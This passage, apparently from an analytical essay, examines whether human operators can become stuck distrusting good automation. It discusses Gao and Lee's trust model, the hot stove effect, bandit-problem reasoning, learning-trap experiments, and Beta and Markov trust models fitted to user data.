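The noise matters at least as much. If the printed variance of 0.1 were correct and the threshold stayed at 0.27, the average wait in the example would be less than ten updates, and there would hardly be a trap. More inertia (a smaller *s*) also shortens the wait. With *s* = 0.1, the example's original wait drops to roughly 40 updates, because each disturbance is as large as before but takes longer to fade. In the simple model, a smaller *s* made escape rarer, because escape required a run of good experiences with the automation. Whether slow-changing trust is harder to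 dislodge therefore depends on whether passing moods or actual evidence cause the fluctuations.

*Martingales and first passage times of AR(1) sequences* (Novikov and Kordzakhia, 2007) proves that waits of this kind have a finite average and that very long ones are exponentially rare. The theorem covers sequences in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a random disturbance, as preference is here once beliefs have settled. It also requires that a single disturbance can be large enough, which in the example means larger than 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.185. If every disturbance were smaller, the carried-over part would fade too fast for them to add up to a crossing, and the operator would never return. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the operator is certain to return eventually, but nobody chose that distribution based on evidence about operators' rare changes of mind.

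Gao and Lee don't specify how long an update lasts. If it is one four-minute trial of the kind they simulated, 100 updates take nearly seven hours, and only about a quarter of the returns would occur within an experiment of 28 such trials. If it is one second, 100 updates take less than two minutes. So we can't tell from the model whether a low-trust state would last long enough to matter in a plant.

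### Gao and Lee's simulation of the two types

Gao and Lee simulated operators using mode-dependent and mode-independent automation, with a perfectly clear interface. The operators' manual capability stayed constant, and the automation was better than manual control except during faults. The two groups behaved alike until the automation recovered. Then operators with mode-independent automation noticed the recovery and started using the automation again, while those with mode-dependent automation tended to stay on manual. Gao and Lee suggest this difference might explain why people returned promptly to recovered automation in some experiments, while trust didn't fully recover in Lee and Moray's pump experiment.

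The simulation demonstrates a trap less clearly. Gao and Lee gave their operators an initial belief in the automation 0.3 higher than their belief in themselves. If the operators' initial belief in themselves was accurate, their preference for the automation would gradually climb to 0.3 during manual control. That is slightly above the threshold, so they would eventually return to the automation even without noise. At a rate of 0.02 per update, a belief that starts 0.6 below its final value needs about 150 updates to get within 0.03 of it, so this slow recovery would look like a trap in a shorter run.

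### What the pasteurisation data tested

To validate the model, Gao and Lee used data from an earlier experiment by See, in which 24 people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant like Lee's. Participants aimed to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. They completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. After a set of trials without faults, ten trials on the second day had steadily growing faults in either automatic or manual control. The third day followed the same pattern, with the faults in the other mode. Half the participants heard continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the rest heard meaningless noise.

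Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials. For each trial, they compared how the simulated and real operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. These are good fits, though each combination had only six participants, and Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by fitting them to the same data. For participants who had the informative sound and met the manual faults first, the model's average trust correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings, and its self-confidence at 0.86. With meaningless noise, the correlation for self-confidence dropped to 0.47, largely because one of the six participants lost confidence abruptly when the manual fault began.

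The fit doesn't extend to the part of the model that produces the trap. Every trial began on automatic control, and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout the trial, so participants could see how well it was working at least once every four minutes. Gao and Lee therefore treated this information as available under both automatic and manual control. In their simulations, operators' beliefs about the automation's capability always moved towards its true value. No participant went long without seeing the automation, unlike the pump operator, who doesn't see the controller for months.

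Gao and Lee treated manual control as mode-dependent, so in that part of the model belief returned towards its initial value. Even there, the data provide little evidence about this return. They varied *b*₀ from a value at which belief returns immediately to one at which it practically never moves. Their intermediate value improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three.

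They also varied the other settings one at a time in the condition with informative sound and manual faults first. The results for three of these settings follow.

| Setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fitted values (θ = 0.27, *s* = 0.5, initial preference 0.3) | 79% |
| θ = 0 | 6% |
| θ = 0.7 | 4% |
| *s* = 0 | 38% |
| *s* = 1 | 77% |
| Initial preference −0.8 | 75% |
| Initial preference 0 | 77% |
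| Initial preference 0.8 | 29% |

A threshold of zero made the simulated operators switch back and forth within trials, whereas real operators mostly spent a whole trial in one mode. A threshold of 0.7 made the simulated operators' first choice permanent and gave the worst fit. Under the noise-free conditions, a threshold that high makes nearly every state self-sustaining, even when the operator knows exactly how good the automation is, because capabilities and beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1 seldom differ by 0.7. The participants did change modes when faults became serious, which rules out that kind of lock-in for this task. It doesn't rule out a trap at θ = 0.27, where missing information is the main cause.

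In the rows for initial preference, Gao and Lee got −0.8 by setting the initial belief in the automation at 0.2 and the initial belief in manual control at 1. The fit barely changed, because the initial belief in the automation soon stops mattering when the automation is mode-independent. But that belief determines whether an operator with mode-dependent automation is trapped.

For an initial preference of 0.8, they swapped the two beliefs. Under the noise-free condition, an operator with an initial belief of 0.2 in their own skill stays on automatic as long as the automation's capability is above −0.07, which it always is. The model therefore predicts that the operator never leaves automatic mode, the reverse of the low-trust trap, and it explains only 29% of the variance. The participants evidently had more confidence in their manual control than the swapped value assumes. Operators who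 did start with such low self-confidence would be a better test of the mechanism.

Trust's inertia hardly affected the model's fit either. Setting *s* to 1, so that trust follows belief without lag, reduced the fit by only two percentage points. Modeling the interface as perfectly clear raised the fit slightly, to 80%, but Gao and Lee rejected that setting because the plant's display was not perfectly clear.

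Gao and Lee plotted their simulated operators' use of automation against the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the points followed a logistic curve with a steepness of 5.13. Under the simple model's slope condition, a curve that shallow allows two stable levels only if the automation's capability exceeds its reputation by at least 0.78. The gap in the worked example is only 0.4, but the operator there still has two self-sustaining modes, because the shallow curve comes from pooling the choices of operators who each switch abruptly.

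Later research supports part of the belief update. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, fitted seven learning rules and a no-learning baseline to the judgements of 240 students, who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. A simple rule with one learning rate, much like Gao and Lee's, came second in five of the eight conditions. A rule with two running estimates fitted best in seven. The slow estimate moves between 1% and 4% of the way towards each new outcome, and the fast one moves between 11% and 44%. Under this rule, people go by the slow estimate until the fast one differs from it by enough to suggest that something has changed. An operator who learns like this could lose faith in a controller after a short run of failures, but could also regain it after a short run of successes if they were still watching.

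The no-learning baseline fit best for between 7% and 47% of the students whose data clearly favoured one rule, depending on the condition. Some of them may have been bored, but a person who doesn't learn would keep a low opinion of automation even while watching it work. Strickland and colleagues told every student after each decision whether the adviser had been right, so we can't tell from their results what happens to people's beliefs about automation once they stop observing it.

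A recent model of driving also leaves this question open. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, recorded 16 people in a driving simulator who could turn a self-driving system on and off. As in Gao and Lee's model, reliance is all or nothing. The driver uses the system when trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough. When fitted separately to each driver, the model matched whether the system was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16.

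To limit the number of parameters, Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that trust changes in the same way whether the system is on or off. Under constant road conditions, their equation has only one steady level of trust, so it can't produce a low-trust trap, however well it fits the data. The experiment wouldn't have revealed one either, because the system worked perfectly throughout and drivers never had to regain trust after a failure. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to test whether letting trust change differently during manual driving would account for the drivers the current model fits poorly.

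## Can a careful learner stay distrustful of good automation?

Even an operator who remembers everything and weighs it correctly can end up permanently distrusting a good controller, because reasoning well about evidence doesn't guarantee getting more of it. Lasting distrust can therefore arise without the crude learning rules that operators follow in both models. Those operators' beliefs drift back towards a first impression when they stop looking, and in Gao and Lee's model they don't switch until a gap in their attitudes passes a threshold.

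### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described a bias that arises when people repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. They called it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

Suppose two operators each try a good controller for a week. One has a lucky week, overrates the controller and keeps using it, so later experience corrects the rating. The other has an unlucky week, underrates the controller and switches it off, so this operator never learns that the rating was too low. Even if lucky and unlucky weeks are equally common, only the underestimates last. Denrell and March conclude that this kind of learning is biased against anything new or variable, which describes most automation in its first months.

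They also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias. An operator who barely reacts to one bad week leaves the controller on and sees it improve, but the same operator will also keep using a bad controller for longer.

The original argument assumed that people avoid an option they think is bad, but many operators only use it less. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains in that case. In the paper's main illustration, a learner sees two results from an option whose true average is zero. If those two average above zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. When single results have a standard deviation of 1, the learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

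This happens because a good first impression leads to more further results, which dilute it more. If the first two results average +1, ten further results with an expected value of zero bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single extra result brings it only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the same holds for any distribution of results and any rule under which a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. It also holds for learners who give recent results more weight, as the user in the simple feedback model does.

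If a learner weights all results equally, the bias fades as results accumulate, so using a controller less slows the recovery of trust but doesn't prevent it. Distrust lasts only if the learner stops using the controller altogether or keeps discounting old evidence. With discounting, low opinions outlast high ones indefinitely.

Denrell then asks whether a Bayesian learner escapes this bias. Such a learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how good the option might be, and revises it by the rules of probability, so a small sample counts for less. The bias disappears when beliefs are averaged over many learners, each with an option drawn from that prior. Their average belief equals the average of the prior, because a rational learner can't expect their next revision to raise or lower their belief on average.

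Yet most of these learners end up below that average. Using the same sampling rule and a prior with mean zero and variance 1, Denrell finds that 53% finish with a negative belief when the results have a variance of 1, and 58% when the variance is 5. Negative beliefs are more common but stay moderate because they rest on few results. They are offset by the positive beliefs, which rest on many results and can move further from zero.

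Among a hundred operators like this, each with a different controller, most would probably rate their own controller as worse than average, even though none had reasoned badly. Distrust can therefore be unwarranted, in that the controller is good, and still be the best conclusion from what the operator has seen.

### The choice as a bandit problem

Statisticians call a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Here, the user chooses between manual work, whose success rate they know, and automation, whose success rate they can learn only by using it. Each use of the automation gets a task done and provides information, and these two purposes can conflict.

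A "greedy" learner picks whatever looks best for the next task and ignores what it could learn from each choice. Suppose it tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average success rate. If the automation fails its trial and manual work succeeds, the automation's average stays at zero and the manual average can never fall that low, so the learner never uses the automation again. With success rates of 90% for the automation and 60% for manual work, this happens to 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of learners right after the two trials.

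A longer trial period makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) contains the first general results on how often greedy learners fail. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that these failures also occur after many initial trials and among modestly optimistic learners. According to *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), greedy learning reliably succeeds in the long run only on problems so easy that any reasonable method would succeed too.

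Even a learner who plans ahead can fail to learn the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose among a few prices. The seller's best policy is the one with the highest expected total profit when later profits count for less than earlier ones. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports Rothschild's finding that a seller who follows the best policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) extended the question to a much wider class of problems and found that the learner's beliefs always settle, but not always on the truth.

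Francetich and Kreps (2019) state in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that in ordinary bandit problems, an optimal decision maker who discounts the future at all has some chance of settling on the worse option. Trying the better option again can mean giving up some expected reward now for an uncertain benefit later. After enough bad luck with that option, the immediate loss outweighs the expected benefit, so the decision maker stops trying it and gets no new evidence that could change the decision.

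Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who is unsure which of two demand curves is correct. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale, so a seller who charges that price learns nothing about which curve is correct, whether or not the customer buys. They prove that a seller who always charges whatever seems most profitable for the next customer can drift to such a price and stay there. Similarly, the pump operator learns nothing about the controller from working by hand, because manual success is just as likely whether the controller is good or bad.

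### A worked example

Suppose manual work succeeds on 60% of tasks and the user knows it. The automation succeeds on 90%, which the user doesn't know. The user's prior for the automation is the distribution Beta(2,1), which leans towards high success rates and has a mean of 2/3. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the user expects the automation to succeed on the next task with probability

(2 + *s*) / (3 + *s* + *f*).

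A user who looks only at the next task uses the automation as long as this is at least 0.6, which simplifies to 2*s* + 1 − 3*f* ≥ 0. The left-hand side starts at 1, rises by 2 with each success and falls by 3 with each failure. The user quits as soon as it drops below zero.

Let *h*(*w*) be the chance that a user whose score is *w* will ever quit. Then

*h*(*w*) = 0.9*h*(*w* + 2) + 0.1*h*(*w* − 3),

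with *h* = 1 for any score below zero and *h* approaching zero as the score grows. Solving this gives *h*(1) = 0.129, so about 13% of users abandon the automation for good. Most of them, 10% of all users, quit because the very first task fails. Another 2.5% quit after a second failure that comes before the third success, and only 0.4% quit later than that. The score rises by 1.5 per task on average, so users who get through the first few tasks are fairly safe.

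Small changes in the assumptions greatly change how many users quit. If users quit on ties, 20% quit instead of 13%. If they start from Beta(1,1), which treats all success rates as equally likely, they expect the automation to succeed half the time and never try it. If they start from Beta(20,10), which keeps the original mean of 2/3 but needs ten times as much evidence to shift, only about 1 in 3,000 quits. Users are therefore less likely to abandon good automation if they start with a favourable opinion that is hard to change.

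Users are also more likely to abandon the automation when its advantage is smaller. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks instead of 90%, 60% of users with the original prior abandon it. Each of them loses 10 successes per hundred tasks instead of 30, but the average loss across all users is larger because so many more abandon it.

If the same user can see the automation's results during manual work, as with mode-independent automation, the score follows the same course and the same 13% lose confidence at some point. But they keep watching, the score climbs again, and all of them return to the automation. On average, they do just under two tasks by hand before returning for good. In a run of a thousand tasks, a user who quits after a first failure and can't see the automation loses about 300 successes, while the average loss for a user who can see it is less than a tenth of one success. Both users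 reason the same way, so the difference comes entirely from what they can observe.

A user who looks further ahead does better with the same information. Suppose each task counts for 10% less than the one before. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) explains that the best strategy under this kind of discounting is to choose the option with the highest Gittins index. An uncertain option's index is the success rate a known alternative would need to be equally attractive, so it includes the value of what the user might learn. After a failure on the first task, the automation's expected success rate is 0.5 but its index is 0.63, so the user keeps using it. After a second failure in a row, the index falls to 0.52 and the user quits.

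This user abandons the automation in about 1.7% of cases. A more patient user would do so less often, but any user who discounts future rewards will still stop using it after a long enough run of early failures.

These users aren't in a low-trust trap in the strict sense, because their beliefs don't drift. Someone who stopped using the automation after a single failure rates it at 0.5. One success, however it came about, would raise that rating to 0.6, and they would start using it again.

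### People who see only half the evidence

Real people differ from the ideal learner in many ways, so experiments are needed to show whether one-sided feedback keeps their trust low. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested this with trust in other people. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, the 120 participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to hand each one €7.50 in the hope of getting back half of a pot enlarged to €30. They thought 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did.

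Some participants learned a stranger's decision only if they had trusted that person (one-sided feedback), while others learned it every time (full feedback). With full feedback, estimates rose to 71% and participants handed over the money 70% of the time. One-sided feedback and no feedback both left people more cynical than full feedback did.

The experiment supports one half of the hot stove argument. One-sided feedback failed to correct participants' low opinion, but it didn't create that opinion, which they already held when they arrived. The one-sided group also learned oddly little. They saw how the strangers they trusted behaved, and if about four in five shared, that alone should have raised their estimates. Perhaps they thought this was because they had picked the right people. An operator who uses a controller only in easy conditions could similarly attribute its successes to those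 conditions, and would then need even more evidence than the worked example suggests.

Politeness may also lead people to test strangers more than machines. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer report a study in which participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% on average. Based on the odds each participant required for an ordinary gamble, only 30% should have handed the money over, but 64% did. The researchers suggest that people feel refusing would insult the other person. By handing the money over, people gather evidence about the stranger that they wouldn't otherwise have. Few operators feel this social pressure with a pump controller, so they may test it less than they would test a stranger.

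Experiments on "learning traps" show the effects of one-sided feedback when people learn about something other than a person. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term for a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. In the task described in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), participants saw cartoon bees that varied in four features and chose whether to harvest honey from each. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned one point, and harvesting from a dangerous one lost three points. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body, so three-quarters of the bees were friendly.

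When participants saw the outcome only for the bees they approached, fewer than 25% learned the two-feature rule. Most settled on a simpler one, such as avoiding every bee with six legs. Following the simpler rule never leads to a sting, so it feels like success, but participants miss a third of the available points. Most participants who saw every outcome learned the two-feature rule.

The finding has replicated well. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful replications, one of which found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment online with 215 people. In the condition that copied the original rewards, 39% of those with one-sided feedback used a one-feature rule in the final test. Across their conditions, the odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature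 rule were about four times as high with full feedback.

Li and colleagues then reversed the payoffs, so that most bees cost a point and only the special combination paid three. With one-sided feedback, the odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule became about eight times as high. They suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention and explore more. The hot stove effect provides a simpler explanation. With the reversed payoffs, people using a one-feature rule now overestimate some bees they should avoid, and they correct this mistake because they lose a point each time they approach one.

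The bee task corresponds to a kind of disuse that a single number for trust can't represent. For example, a controller might fail only during start-ups on thick juice. An operator who has seen two such failures might conclude that it can't handle start-ups, and run every start-up by hand. This operator uses the controller daily and may trust it in general, but will never find out that it works well for start-ups on thin juice.

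Even evidence from outside the learner's own experience may not change a belief like this. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped learners watch a partner who followed the best rule, and although some escaped, most stayed trapped.

### When giving up is reasonable

The 13% in the worked example looks like a plain failure because the reader knows that the automation succeeds nine times out of ten, but the user doesn't know this. Under the Beta(2,1) prior, the user starts with a 36% chance that the automation is worse than manual work. That chance rises to 65% after one failure and 82% after two, so on the user's evidence, quitting at that point is probably right.

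With the 10% discount, carrying on after a first failure is worth only about 0.11 of a successful task more than quitting, so quitting would be better if resetting the controller took more effort than that. But if the automation in fact succeeds 90% of the time, a user who quits loses about three successful tasks at the same discount. The two figures differ so much because most of the possibilities the user has to consider are less favourable than the true one.

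The number of tasks ahead also matters. Francetich and Kreps describe a schedule under which the decision maker is certain to learn the truth eventually. The decision maker experiments on occasions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise does whatever looks best. The user in the example would make ten scheduled trials in the first thousand tasks. Even if the automation never worked, the user would lose only about six successes to these trials, far fewer than the 300 lost by giving up on good automation at the start. Someone who expects to do a thousand tasks and cares about the last as much as the first has no good reason to give up on the automation permanently after one failure.

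A decision rule that guarantees learning can be a poor choice for someone who discounts the future heavily. Francetich and Kreps simulated several rules, including Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is currently the best one. Thompson sampling is popular in computer science because it reliably finds the truth in the long run, but under discounting it could do worse than rules that account for the losses from each experiment. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes a related trade-off in people. In a task with a learning trap, young children explored more than adults and understood the task better, but exploring in such a task can lead to greater losses than playing safe.

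Failed trials also differ in how much harm they do. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes a conference paper in which Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention the theory that people underestimate others because misplaced trust hurts more than a missed opportunity. The same reasoning would justify an operator's caution with a controller that can ruin a whole batch.

These calculations assume that the automation's success rate never changes. The pump controller's changed the night it was repaired, which weakens the case for staying on manual. Suppose a working controller would gain the operator 0.3 of a success on each of the next hundred tasks, or 30 in total, and that one trial is enough to tell whether it works. If trying a controller that is still broken loses 0.3 of a success, a trial is worthwhile once the chance of a repair exceeds 1%. If it would ruin work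 worth ten successes, the chance has to exceed 25%. In a plant where technicians fix most faults overnight, the chance of a repair is well above 25% by the next morning, so an operator who stays on manual for months is making a mistake even if a failed trial would do that much damage.

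## Can the models fitted to people's trust represent a trap?

Most of the models fitted to people's trust allow only one stable level of trust for a given quality of automation, so they can't represent a low-trust trap, however well they fit the data. If two operators differ only in how much they trust the controller at first, a trap preserves that difference for as long as the controller stays the same. In nearly all the fitted models, the difference disappears over time because trust follows the automation's performance, which operators see whether or not they rely on the automation.

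### Trust as a running record of performance

The oldest of these models comes from the simulated juice plant. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run the plant for 60 trials over three days, with a pump fault on trials 26 and 40. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, trust grew slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled each trust rating as a function of the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form:

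*T*(*t*) = *φT*(*t* − 1) + *a* × output(*t*) − *b* × fault(*t*)

Here *φ* is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If two operators see the same output and the same faults, the gap between their trust levels shrinks to *φ* times its previous size on every trial. If *φ* were 0.8, for example, a gap of five points on a ten-point scale would fall to 1.6 after five trials and to about half a point after ten.

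Lee and Moray added an equation for reliance in 1994. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give it in this form:

automatic(*t*) = *φ*₁ × automatic(*t* − 1) + *A*₁ × (*T* − *SC*)(*t*) + *A*₂ × bias + noise

The left-hand side is the percentage of automatic control, and the bias is the person's leaning towards manual control. Reliance depends on trust here but doesn't directly affect it.

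Trust can also affect later trust indirectly, because the plant's output partly depends on whether the operator or the automation runs the pumps. Suppose one extra point of trust eventually raises the use of automatic control by 20 percentage points, and the resulting change in output raises trust by another half a point. Each round of feedback is then half the size of the last, so trust still settles at a single level. If the change in output raised trust by two points instead, the rounds would grow until the operator used automatic control either always or never, and both extremes could be stable. The two equations could therefore produce a trap if this feedback were strong enough, but neither includes the effect of reliance on output.

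### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's 2021 model treats trust as a tally of good and bad experiences. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) fitted it to data from 130 people, who each searched drone photographs for threats over 100 trials with help from an automated detector.

The model uses two counts, *α* for good experience and *β* for bad, which start at *α*₀ and *β*₀. Each success by the detector adds *w*ₛ to *α*, and each failure adds *w*_f to *β*. Predicted trust is *α*/(*α* + *β*), the mean of a Beta distribution with these parameters. As experience accumulates, the starting counts matter less, and trust approaches the same long-run level as in the simple feedback model with failures counting *w*_f/*w*ₛ times as much as successes. Each person has only one such level, whatever their starting trust.

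In the Beta model, trust approaches its final level slowly because each new outcome is added to a larger total. If the counts start at 400 and each trial adds 2.5, the gap to the final level halves after 160 trials but takes another 320 to halve again. In Lee and Moray's equation, every halving takes the same number of trials. A person who follows the Beta model could therefore distrust good automation for a very long time after a bad start without being in a trap.

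The model counts every outcome, which suits Chung and Yang's experiment because a screen told participants after each trial whether the detector had been right. If people could see outcomes only when they relied on the detector, the counts would stop changing once people stopped relying on it, and trust would stay where it was, as in the simple model without drift.

*Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* describes a recent Beta-type model with functions for forgetting and drift, which let trust decline or recover as conditions change. With forgetting alone, trust still has one steady level, but it can have two if the evidence people get also depends on how much they use the automation.

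For example, suppose the pump operator from the simple model again uses the controller half the time when trust is 0.55, with a steepness of 12. The success and failure counts start at 2 and 8, each observed outcome adds 1 to its count, and everything learned since the start fades by 4% per occasion. If the controller succeeds 90% of the time and the operator always sees the outcome, trust settles at about 0.70. If the operator sees the outcome only when using the controller, trust settles at either 0.24 or 0.67, depending on where it started. The Beta model can therefore represent a trap after a fairly small change, but testing that version would require an experiment in which people don't see the results of automation they aren't using.

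### Disbelievers

Chung and Yang also looked for types of user. They described each person by two numbers: the average of the logarithm of their trust ratings, and how far those ratings strayed from the Beta model's predictions. An algorithm called k-means clustering then sorted people with similar numbers into three groups:

- **Bayesian decision makers** (91 people) had fairly high trust, which the model predicted well.
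- **Disbelievers** (25 people, or 19%) had low trust, which the model predicted almost as well.
- **Oscillators** (14 people) had trust that swung widely from trial to trial.

Guo and Yang had found the same three types with automation that was right 70% to 90% of the time. Chung and Yang's detector was right 62% to 70% of the time.

The fitted values suggest that disbelievers have a low personal baseline. A disbeliever with the group's average values starts with trust of about 0.18, and a failure moves their counts 15 times as much as a success. With a detector that is right 66% of the time, their trust falls towards 0.11. With the same detector, a typical Bayesian decision maker's trust starts at 0.64 and rises towards 0.70.

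With these values, a disbeliever who had completed 100 trials with the 66% detector would then need about 1,060 faultless trials, or more than four hours at the experiment's pace, for their trust to reach 0.5. If the detector were right 90% of the time, their trust would level off at 0.37. At 99%, it would eventually approach 0.87. These are rough estimates that extrapolate far beyond the reliabilities Chung and Yang tested, but they show that the model can produce very persistent distrust with only one steady state.

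The oscillators are harder to interpret. With their average values, predicted trust stays close to 0.52 throughout the experiment, so their swings count as noise in the model. If anyone in the sample was jumping between two stable levels of trust, they would probably have been clustered into this group.

#### Who becomes a disbeliever?

Before the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires covering 28 traits and attitudes, seven of which differed between the groups. Disbelievers expected less benefit from automation than Bayesian decision makers did (5.24 against 5.73 out of 7) and were less inclined to expect automation to be nearly perfect. They also scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, although the difference from Bayesian decision makers was not quite statistically significant. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion,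 intellect and masculinity, which here means a belief in distinct gender roles. With 28 comparisons, one or two differences would probably appear by chance.

Chung and Yang then used the seven traits to predict each person's type with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into groups. The tree was right 70% of the time, which is no better than guessing that everyone is a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 people (70%) were.

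The tree is better at spotting unusual users. It identified 88% of disbelievers and all oscillators. But if the people it classified had the same mix of types as the whole sample, it must also have misclassified about 40% of Bayesian decision makers. It might help decide who gets extra training, but it would be a poor basis for more consequential decisions.

#### Trap or low baseline?

The disbelievers in this experiment saw how the detector performed on every trial, so they weren't in a trap that depends on missing information. They also checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. Their low expectations before the experiment also fit a low baseline.

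Their distrust may have been partly warranted. According to earlier research, automation starts to help at about 70% reliability, and this detector was at or below that level. Overall reliability is also a poor guide to how much people should have trusted the detector. At 62%, only 8 of its 44 alarms were correct, but 54 of its 56 all-clears were, so a sensible user would have checked the alarms and mostly believed the all-clears. At 70%, two-thirds of alarms and three-quarters of all-clears were correct.

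Still, disbelievers scored lower overall, with 963 points out of 1,500 compared with 1,082 for Bayesian decision makers. Checking the photographs took them away from a second task, keeping a drifting circle on target, and they scored much lower on it. They scored about the same as everyone else at detecting threats. This suggests they checked too much, although they may also have been worse at the second task to begin with.

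Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) found similar people in an online driving study, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*. Participants watched a recorded automated drive through ten intersections and rated their trust after each one. The researchers divided the 138 people they analysed into a "confident" and a "skeptical" group. The skeptical group started with lower trust, lost it faster when the car braked late and hard, and still had lower trust as it recovered afterwards. Some people's trust stayed low throughout, even after the car had driven well. Participants could press a key to show that they wanted to take over, but the recording continued regardless, so a lack of evidence can't explain their distrust. Ten intersections are too few to tell whether they would eventually have come to trust the car.

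Telling a trap from a low baseline requires data on the same person with different histories. Researchers could randomly give some people a run of early successes and others early failures, and then give everyone the same automation for a long time. If people have a low baseline, both groups should end up with similar levels of trust. If there is a trap, some people with bad early experiences should stay distrustful while similar people with good ones don't. Half of each group would see the automation's results only when they use it, since the loop should produce a lasting difference only in that half.

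A period of compulsory use would provide another test. If a person has a low baseline, their trust would fall again afterwards, however well the period went. If they are in a trap, their trust would fall again after a short period but last after a longer one that raised it above the unstable level. Comparing a person's trust in several systems would also help. A low baseline should show up in most of them, and a trap only in those with which the person has had a bad start.

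A low baseline can also lead to a trap, since someone who starts with trust of 0.18 would seldom use a controller that they can judge only by using it. Disbelievers may therefore be most at risk, although these experiments couldn't have trapped them.

### Moving between hidden states

Markov models put a person in one of a few states, such as low or high trust, instead of giving trust a number. They assign a probability to each possible move between states. In a hidden-state model, researchers infer the state from behaviour and ratings.

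Suppose that on each occasion, a person with low trust has a 1% chance of moving to high trust, and a person with high trust has a 3% chance of moving to low trust. In the long run, the share of time spent in low trust is

0.03 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 75%.

A spell of low trust lasts 100 occasions on average. Low trust is therefore both common and long-lasting, but it isn't a second steady state, because the effect of people's initial trust fades. If one group starts entirely in low trust and another entirely in high trust, the difference between the groups' shares of people with low trust shrinks by 4% per occasion. After 100 occasions, 75% of the first group and 74% of the second have low trust.

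After ten occasions, 92% of the first group but only 25% of the second have low trust, so a short experiment could easily give the false impression that the two groups have settled at different levels.

#### Letting the moves depend on reliance

Suppose a person's trust can change only when they use the automation. Each time they use it, the chance of switching from low to high trust is 10%, and the chance of switching from high to low is one in 30. If they used it equally often in both states, their trust would be low 25% of the time in the long run. But if they use it on 10% of occasions when trust is low and on 90% when it is high, the chances of switching on any given occasion become 1% and 3%, and their trust is low 75% of the time.

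The loop between trust and reliance has tripled the share of low trust, but there is still only one long-run outcome, because the chance of using the automation is fixed within each state and so the overall chance of moving to the other state is fixed too. If distrustful people never used the automation, everyone would eventually reach low trust and stay there. Two states can produce two lasting outcomes only if people can never leave either one.

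The noisy versions of the feedback models, like the Markov models, have a single long-run distribution. But in the feedback models, low trust lasts because distrustful people stop observing the automation, and the equations predict how a better controller or compulsory use would affect it. A Markov model with fixed probabilities can represent lasting low trust, but it doesn't explain why it lasts or predict what would end it.

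#### A model with trust and self-confidence

Williams and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 340 people who played ten rounds of an online game. Players steered a penguin around obstacles and chose before each round whether to switch on an automatic assistant. The model has four hidden states, which combine low or high trust with low or high self-confidence. The chances of moving between states depend on whether the player had more or fewer collisions and took more or less time than before, and on how the assistant was set. This gives 18 sets of probabilities.

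Low trust combined with high self-confidence looks much like the trap that Gao and Lee's model predicts. In all 18 cases, self-confident players with low trust had at least an 85% chance of still having it in the next round. They turned on the assistant only about 10% of the time. High trust was almost as persistent when players were self-confident, with at least a 92% chance of lasting in 16 of the 18 cases. Trust changed much more readily when players lacked self-confidence.

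These results fit a loop in which people who feel able to manage alone stop trying the assistant, but there are other explanations. Williams and colleagues assumed that one set of probabilities describes everyone. If some people never want help, such a model has to represent them as being in a low-trust state that rarely ends, even though their low trust isn't caused by a lack of evidence.

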